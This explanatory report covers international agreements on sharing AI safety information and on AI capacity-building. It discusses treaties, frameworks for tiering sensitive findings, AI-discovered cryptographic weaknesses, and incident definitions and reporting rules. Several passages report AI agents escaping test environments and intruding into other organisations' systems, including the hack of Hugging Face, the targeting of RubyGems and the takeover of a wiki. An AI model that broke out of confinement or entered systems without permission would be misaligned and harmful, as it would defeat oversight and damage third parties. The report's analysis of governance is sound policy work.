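# International Agreements on Sharing AI Safety Information and Building AI Capacity in Poorer Countries

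## What these agreements cover and what makes them binding

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. In one, governments tell each other about the risks they foresee from the most advanced AI systems, the results of tests, and accidents that have already happened. In the other, richer states help poorer ones to use and govern AI themselves, with money, computing power, training or freely available models. Since 2023 governments have signed many documents on both subjects, most of which create no legal duties. The Council of Europe (2024) did open a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but two years later the treaty had only one of the five ratifications it needs.

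### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so most leading companies guard them closely. If a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called an open-weight model.

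Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, explains that regulators like this measure because more training compute has tended to bring more capability and because governments can watch the concentrated supply chain for chips. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the treaty proposals in the review would start to apply at lower levels, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability,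 so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Two researchers cited in the review would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months, which few treaty bodies could do.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving its users. The results are hard to interpret, partly because small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a score. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not show that it could help a novice make a weapon.

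AI safety institutes are the government bodies that run such tests and study the risks, though some have other official names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The review lists institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as of early 2025. Several have begun to compare their test methods.

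Even fewer places have a company that builds frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the six companies that signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All six are headquartered in the United States. Most of their closest foreign competitors, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. Google does much of its AI research in London, and France has Mistral, but there are few other examples outside the United States and China.

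### Two flows

Safety information originates with the companies that develop frontier AI, and the governments nearest to them get it first. According to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed to give the US government early versions of their models so that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test them before release. A government with no frontier developer in its country has much less to bargain with, and mostly depends on what the companies publish and what the US, British or Chinese government chooses to pass on.

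Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons that researchers give for preferring international agreements to purely national rules. Harm from AI can cross borders. The hardware supply chain is global, so no state can check compliance alone. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, adapt and govern AI with its own people and institutions. Its main obstacle is funding, whereas the main obstacle to sharing safety information is secrecy. A test result can be sent to 190 governments at almost no cost, but it may expose a company's secrets or help an attacker. An hour on a cluster of chips serves only one user, and somebody has to pay for it. Researchers often treat the two subjects separately. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, leave global inequality out of their review because the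 safety proposals they examine do not directly apply to it.

### Who takes part

Most countries had no part in the early agreements. In a sample of major international efforts on AI governance outside the UN, only seven countries had taken part in every one, and 118, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none. These figures come from the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, whose co-chairs summarise its report in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*.

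The smaller figure, for countries that took part in every effort, could not have exceeded seven because the sample included a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it covers efforts only up to 2024. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew wider participation. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports that the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing the declaration. Roughly a hundred of the UN's 193 members still did not sign, and a signature does not prove that a country had much say in the text.

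UN documents usually use three lists to identify the countries most in need. Least developed countries, of which there were 44 at the start of 2026, have low incomes, poor health and schooling, and high exposure to economic and environmental shocks. The 32 landlocked developing countries face higher trade costs and can reach undersea internet cables only through their neighbours. The 39 small island developing states have small, remote economies that one storm can wreck. Some countries are on two lists, such as Chad (least developed and landlocked) and Tuvalu (least developed and a small island state). The lists are only a rough guide to which countries lack AI capacity. Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, counts as a small island developing state, while Nigeria, Pakistan and Ghana are on none of the lists.

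The diplomacy began in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration centred on safety. The Seoul summit of May 2024 launched the plan for a network of safety institutes, and the Council of Europe's treaty followed that September. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts put more weight on investment and access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign. That August, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The New Delhi Declaration marked a further change of tone from Bletchley, MeriTalk notes, by stressing "industry-led voluntary measures". The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai, followed in July 2026. There were three further developments in September: a G20 text on AI and growth,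 a US announcement of a channel with China for AI incidents, and the White House accord. G20 leaders are due to meet in Florida in December 2026.

### From treaty to declaration

A treaty is the strongest kind of agreement between states. International law binds the states that ratify one to carry out its terms in good faith. A state that breaches a treaty must stop and make good the damage. If the breach is serious enough, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty and take proportionate countermeasures. They often cannot take the state to court, because international courts can hear cases only against states that have accepted their jurisdiction. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

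A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement, usually between two governments or agencies, that records what each intends to do. Officials like it because it is quick, seldom needs a parliament's approval and normally creates no legal duty. Some memorandums are binding, though. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that one between Kenya and Somalia about their maritime boundary was a treaty. Under an ordinary memorandum, a partner that does nothing risks losing the other's cooperation. If one safety institute stops sending test results, the other will probably stop too, and an institute that needs those results may be hurt more by losing them than by a legal claim that no court can hear.

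UN General Assembly resolutions carry weight because many states back them, but they are recommendations to member states. A government that votes for one and then ignores it can expect criticism and perhaps embarrassment. Resolutions do have force inside the UN, because the Assembly can use them to create a body and give it a budget.

Summit declarations, such as the New Delhi Declaration and the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, are weaker still. A government that disregards one risks little beyond bad press, and signing one can commit it to little. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the speech that Michael Kratsios, head of the US delegation, gave in New Delhi. The United States still signed the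 declaration, which was consistent with that position because the text relies on voluntary measures.

Normally, only a treaty legally binds states. The other forms are ranked by their practical weight, and this order can change depending on how the agreements are used. For example, two institutes that exchange results every month under a memorandum may well achieve more than a treaty that very few states have ratified.

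### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the provision closest to the sharing of safety information is Article 25, paragraph 2. Under this provision, the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" on aspects of AI that may significantly help or harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "as appropriate" lets each party judge when it applies. The article is not suited to urgent warnings because it sets no deadline, format or contact point. Nor is the treaty's separate reporting requirement, under which parties tell a conference of all the parties how they apply the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The first report may come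 as late as two years after a state joins.

The treaty has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. In an explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the Council of Europe (2024) reads the security exception narrowly, so that the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. Even so, a finding that a model can help to attack a power grid or make a pathogen is the sort of finding that a government would call a security matter.

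The treaty is stricter on research. It generally does not apply to AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the duty to exchange information still covers these systems. Parties should therefore tell each other about significant risks found in a laboratory before release, which is when a developer first learns what a new frontier model can do. This is probably the treaty's most useful clause for anyone who wants governments to share safety information.

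The convention offers little on capacity building. Article 25 encourages parties to assist states outside the treaty, again "as appropriate", and the Council of Europe adds that this support need not include money.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty cannot take effect before February 2027, because at least three months must pass after the fifth ratification. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified.

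Only the Council's members, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped negotiate the treaty may sign it. None of the eleven is in Africa. All other countries, including China and India, have to wait until the treaty is in force and then need an invitation that all existing parties agree to.

Once in force, the treaty would have limited means of enforcement. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and no court would have automatic jurisdiction. Any party could leave at any time with three to four months' notice. If a government withheld a relevant test result, the main risk it would face is difficult questions from the other parties.

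### When a government deals with companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a different kind of agreement because only one government was involved. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to set up four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it independently. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

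The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves, with a vague reference to laws that might come later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

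The accord could still do some good abroad, since making a model safer also benefits people who use it in other countries. But it gives other states no rights. If a company dropped its outside auditor, no foreign government would have grounds for a complaint, and reports from the four layers go to the company's own board. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. If that happened again to a hospital or ministry in another country, nothing in the four layers would oblige the company or the US government to tell that country's government.

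## Which safety information governments can share, and why they withhold it

When a new frontier model turns out to be dangerous, the company that built it usually knows first, and sometimes one government does too. How much they can safely share depends on the kind of information.

### Six kinds of safety information

Evaluation methods are the questions, tasks and software that testers use to examine a model. Companies and AI safety institutes both write them, and sharing them helps the newest institutes most, because they would otherwise spend months building their own. Much of this material is harmless to share. Britain's institute, for example, gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Elicitation techniques, which draw out dangerous abilities that a model does not show when simply asked, are more sensitive because a criminal could use a leaked technique just as well as a tester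 could.

At first, only the developer and any institute that has tested a model have its evaluation results. Governments whose networks the model could attack would like to see them. Companies publish some alarming results. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. An announcement like this gives an attacker little useful information, but a full set of scores is riskier because it may show a rival which lines of research are working.

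A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, either in an AI model or in other software that a model has examined. The people who can repair the flaw need the details from whoever found it, and so may organisations that have to protect themselves until it is repaired. Leaking these details does more damage than leaking any other kind of safety information, because a precise description of a flaw gives an attacker most of what they need to exploit it.

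Companies hold the details of their safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse and security around a model's weights. Sharing those details would let other developers copy a good safeguard, but anyone who knows exactly how a filter works can look for a way round it. Some safeguards are safe to share even with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

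Capability forecasts are estimates of what future models will be able to do. Companies have the best evidence because they can test models months before release. A good forecast would help any government plan its defences, but a leaked one could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. More general forecasts can be public. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint warning issued in June 2026 by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies told governments and businesses that they had months, not years, to prepare.

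Incident reports describe harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. The company that runs the system and the victim hold most of the facts, and other possible victims would benefit from knowing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted the next month that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If a detailed report leaks before the company has fixed the weaknesses it describes, attackers can learn from it where to try next.

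### Thurnherr's three tiers

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, and its members promised to share research and test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to work out what that means for the British and American institutes, which know more than their partners because they have frontier AI companies in their own jurisdictions.

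Under her framework, an institute first asks whether sharing an item would do some good, such as building trust between the institutes, helping the others do more of the work, or bringing governments closer to agreement on standards so that companies face fewer conflicting demands. It then asks whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could speed up research into more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the item. If either is yes, it should keep the item from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it should decide case by case, according to domestic priorities.

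| Tier | Information | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Preliminary safety research; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; test results, once the model is released | Decide case by case |
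| "High trust" | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one ally |

Detailed evaluation methods are in the middle tier because they can include elicitation techniques. Forecasts are also in this tier because a prediction that a model will be useful for a particular crime may encourage criminals to steal it.

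A test result moves to a less sensitive tier when the company releases its model. Before release, a leak could help a commercial competitor or a rival state. Afterwards a leak would do less harm, although Thurnherr warns that a company may still resent an institute that publishes details without its consent. Waiting until release makes sense for the institute, but a foreign government that learns of a model's hacking ability only then has lost its best chance to prepare.

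Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that a result on one topic may be far more sensitive than a result on another. She also notes that her scoring leaves out the staff time that sharing takes, the risk that every institute ends up using the same flawed methods, and the difficulty of changing a strategy once others have adopted it.

A bigger limitation for international agreements is that the framework is about what serves Britain and the United States, and has no test for how badly or how soon another government needs the information. That is reasonable in advice to two institutes, but the other parties to an agreement would want such a test.

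### What rivals could work on together

Thurnherr's network consists mostly of friendly governments. Bucknall and colleagues consider a harder case, research cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. Thurnherr is one of their paper's 22 authors, so where the two papers agree, they are not fully independent.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety research between rivals. The research might make AI more capable in general, such as when a technique that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. It might help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets about other technology. For example, researchers may need to know a country's networks in detail to estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to them. Finally, a rival might use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

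They then apply these risks to four areas of research and judge two to be less difficult than the others. One is verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. Verification can be designed to reveal only limited information. For example, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries can fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival could still try to build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security. To reduce the first danger, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

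The other promising area is protocols, which are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. The main risk is political, since states and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries.

Sharing infrastructure is harder because the chips that run safety experiments can also be used to build something harmful. Joint evaluations are harder too, because tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers involve information that states guard closely.

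The two papers use different criteria but favor sharing much the same material. Thurnherr worries about losing the companies' goodwill, while Bucknall and colleagues worry more about sabotage. Both would share definitions and standards. Thurnherr puts test software such as Inspect in her safest tier. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing it would probably not expose sensitive information, though they warn that general software for safety research could also make frontier models more capable, perhaps only slightly. Almost everything that both would share is general knowledge about how to examine AI. A government could not learn from any of this that a particular model had become dangerous, which is what it would most want to know in an emergency.

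### Reasons for withholding, and replies

Companies own most of the information about particular models, and governments often see it under a promise of confidentiality. If an institute passes on too much, a company may stop cooperating. Thurnherr accepts that companies' goodwill would matter less if the law let institutes demand answers. Where it doesn't, governments could at least negotiate agreements that let an institute tell others which kind of danger it found and how serious it is, while keeping the model's design secret.

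The companies' own promises do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, surveyed documents up to October 2025 for commitments to notify governments. Anthropic had promised to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

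Classification is a stricter barrier, because officials who pass classified information to someone without clearance may go to prison. It protects intelligence sources and can preserve a lead over rivals. Allies still exchange classified material, and intelligence services have long written reports in two parts, with a sanitised summary for people without clearance. But secure channels run mainly between close allies, so everyone else may get only the summary, and a government has less reason to spend money on advice if it cannot see the evidence.

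Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Bucknall and colleagues note that American academics who work with colleagues in rival countries may have to consult the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. The penalties can be severe, so a cautious university or company may prefer not to share information. But American rules generally exempt published information. Governments also issue the licences and can license their own exchanges, so they have less reason than companies to withhold information because of export controls.

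Competition law is also mainly a problem for companies, and does not stop one government from warning another. It forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict output together, and regulators can treat an exchange of commercial plans as evidence of collusion. Two AI companies that discussed when to release their next models, or agreed to delay them, would run a legal risk. Narrow safety warnings are much less risky. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

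Companies have in fact found ways to share. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's publicly available models and published what they found. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a standing agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it covers three kinds of information:

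- vulnerabilities that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and that limit probably also helps with competition law. It is unclear how the companies carry it out or how often they use it. It allows four competitors to share some of the most important safety information without informing any government. This may speed up the response, since the recipients have the engineers to act on a warning. But a company can fix only its own models. It cannot tell a foreign hospital to disconnect its computers, and the hospital's government may not know there is a threat to ask about.

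The last reason for secrecy is that describing a danger can teach people how to cause it. Governments can often leave out the method and still tell others that the danger exists, how serious it is and what to do about it. Some risk remains, because a skilled attacker who learns that a weakness exists knows it is worth searching for. Leaving out the method works best when people can protect themselves without knowing the details.

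### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A case that emerged late in 2026 shows why governments withhold some safety information. It involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Nearly every country relies on the same few cryptographic methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google discovered weaknesses in some of them. The companies told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. The administration and the companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer and kept it secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear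 whether all of them did.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

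At least one other government already knew of the discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the methods affected and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency also called for stronger encryption that day, but the American announcement alone could have prompted that call.

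The United States withheld the details from most governments but shared them with a trusted ally, which is close to what Thurnherr's framework would recommend. The answer to both of her questions is yes, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and a leak could help attackers.

The partial secrecy caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Independent experts could do little to clarify the situation. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that they risk losing access to further information if they speak out. His *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) adds that the US body responsible for civilian encryption standards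 published only one statement, with no technical details. A foreign government without contacts at the NSA therefore had few people to ask.

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic handled a separate discovery more openly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them for others to check. Openness was less risky in that case because Anthropic believed the results had no practical consequences for present systems. Even so, the US government is the only one Anthropic is known to have consulted.

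On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI gave their account of the secret discoveries in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement mentions no other government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause in their research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work.

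The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when experts need time to assess a discovery and prepare a defence, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography has become strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on her authority, because mathematicians often make the same discovery independently, as two companies did here.

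A pause could still help, since even a year's delay could give many organisations time to change their systems. But her argument implies that secrecy works only for a limited time. If someone else is likely to find the weakness anyway, each month that a government withholds this information makes the countries that have not been told less safe.

### Which governments to tell, and when

A sensible rule would treat the advice, the list of affected systems and the method of attack separately.

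The advice should go to every government at the same time, as soon as experts have confirmed the problem and governments can do something useful about it. A private message to 190 governments would probably leak within days, so the advice may as well be public. In this case the replacement standards already existed. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in June to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, but the warning about the AI discoveries came only in December. Some of the delay may have been necessary to check the findings and prepare the companies, but the administration has not explained it.

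The list of affected systems is more sensitive. Cybersecurity agencies need it to decide what to replace first, and those that can keep a secret should have it well before the public announcement. That group should extend beyond the Five Eyes to countries such as Germany, France and Japan, which have capable agencies and large economies to protect. The method should go only to the few experts who must check it, until the most important systems are safe or there are signs that someone else has found it. That could be a long wait, because although Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

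China should get the same public advice as everyone else, but not the method. This follows the precedent of permissive action links, for which the United States shared the lock but not the weapon design. American banks and companies exchange data with Chinese ones, so better encryption in China would also protect some Americans.

Leaving all these decisions to the NSA would be unwise. The agency protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit when other countries are slow to repair their encryption. There is no evidence that this influenced the timing in 2026, but other governments cannot rule it out. They would have more reason to trust a timetable they had helped to agree in advance.

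A warning is also less useful to a country that cannot act on it. Whitehouse told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. In countries where many people use old phones and ministries run unsupported software, following the same advice requires buying new equipment and finding engineers to install it.

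### Secrecy about the tests themselves

In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. According to VandeHei, the NSA plays a larger part in this testing than the public knew. The agency examines unreleased models and sometimes delays their release, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and could not find out why the government keeps it hidden.

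This secrecy is harder to defend than silence about the cryptographic weaknesses. Some details need protection, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass, and the NSA's methods may reveal what it can do. But the government could publish which models it tests, what kinds of danger it looks for and who decides whether a model may go ahead. These facts are close to the evaluation standards in Thurnherr's safest tier, and publishing them would not expose a company's design or help anyone carry out an attack. Without them, a foreign health ministry that wants to use an American model cannot find out whether the NSA objected to an earlier version, or why.

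## What counts as an AI incident, and when a state should warn others

Governments have to agree on what an AI incident is before they can promise to warn each other of one. The main international attempt to define one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Its definitions aren't legally binding, but they closely follow the wording of the EU's AI Act, which companies must obey.

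### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, separate harm that has happened from harm that might happen. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
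- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI incident is serious if it kills someone, seriously harms someone's health, or does serious damage to rights, property, communities or the environment. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a two-day blackout from which the grid fully recovers might not qualify unless it also caused another kind of serious harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

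An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, it is a serious hazard. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and flaws in a system's design or training that have not yet caused harm. A model that engineers switch off seconds before it shuts down a power station and a badly chosen set of training data are both hazards, but only the first would clearly be a serious one.

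Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. This probably made the definitions easier to agree on, but it means that two governments may disagree about whether the same event should be reported.

### What the OECD wants in a report

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a common form for reporting incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They chose its 29 items from 88 in four existing sources, including a public database of AI incidents and an OECD portal for product recalls. Seven items are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity (from hazard to disaster) and the type of harm.

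The 22 optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Others cover the system's training data, how independently it was acting, and what anyone has done to stop the harm.

The short mandatory list suits a form that anyone can fill in, since a member of the public may not know which model a bank or hospital uses. But it is too short for a warning between governments, because a ministry could complete every mandatory field without identifying which company's model was involved or when the event took place. Perset and colleagues expect some users to make more fields mandatory, and governments should require the developer, the model and version, the time, and whether the event is over. Any widely circulated warning should omit the optional field for steps to reproduce the incident.

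The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports. It is useful for studying trends, but it cannot warn anyone about an incident before the news media report it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that governments often group together as "information sharing". Information sharing proper is a continuing exchange of findings between parties who trust each other, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, normally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the problem and recovering from it, and is mostly done by the developer's own staff. A government may be well prepared for one of these but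 not another. For example, its office may receive reports promptly but have no engineers to act on them in an emergency.

The Forum, which represents the leading developers, wants narrow criteria for mandatory reports, with near misses left to voluntary sharing. It argues that too many reports would make the important ones harder to notice, and that companies would share less voluntarily if what they shared could trigger a legal duty. It also warns that reports will be unreliable if rules set short deadlines on the assumption that the company already knows the cause.

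The point about voluntary exchanges is good, and a reporting law could address it by not treating what a company says in those exchanges as a report. The complaint about deadlines is weaker, because companies can leave the cause blank in a first report and add it later. The companies that would have to file reports also have an obvious interest in filing few. The Forum says that sharing among its members has already led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

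### Reporting under the EU's AI Act

For the purposes of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition is nearly the same, but it requires a breach of fundamental rights to be serious.

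Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission told companies to expect these rules from August 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since given stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until August 2028. The reporting deadlines will therefore have little practical effect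 until those dates. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment did little except give the EU more time.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the EU did not postpone. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law does not translate this into days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does, and OpenAI is among the companies that have signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time limits:

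| Event | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

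### The first cases in Brussels

The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from its confinement during a security test, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). OpenAI reported that case to the AI Office. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported an earlier case, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made the RubyGems case public in September, about four months after it happened, and allege that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI describes the agents' tasks as harmless and says it could not confirm the allegation.

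Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which thousands of its agents took over a German-language wiki in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took this to be a report about the wiki, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The spokesperson may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

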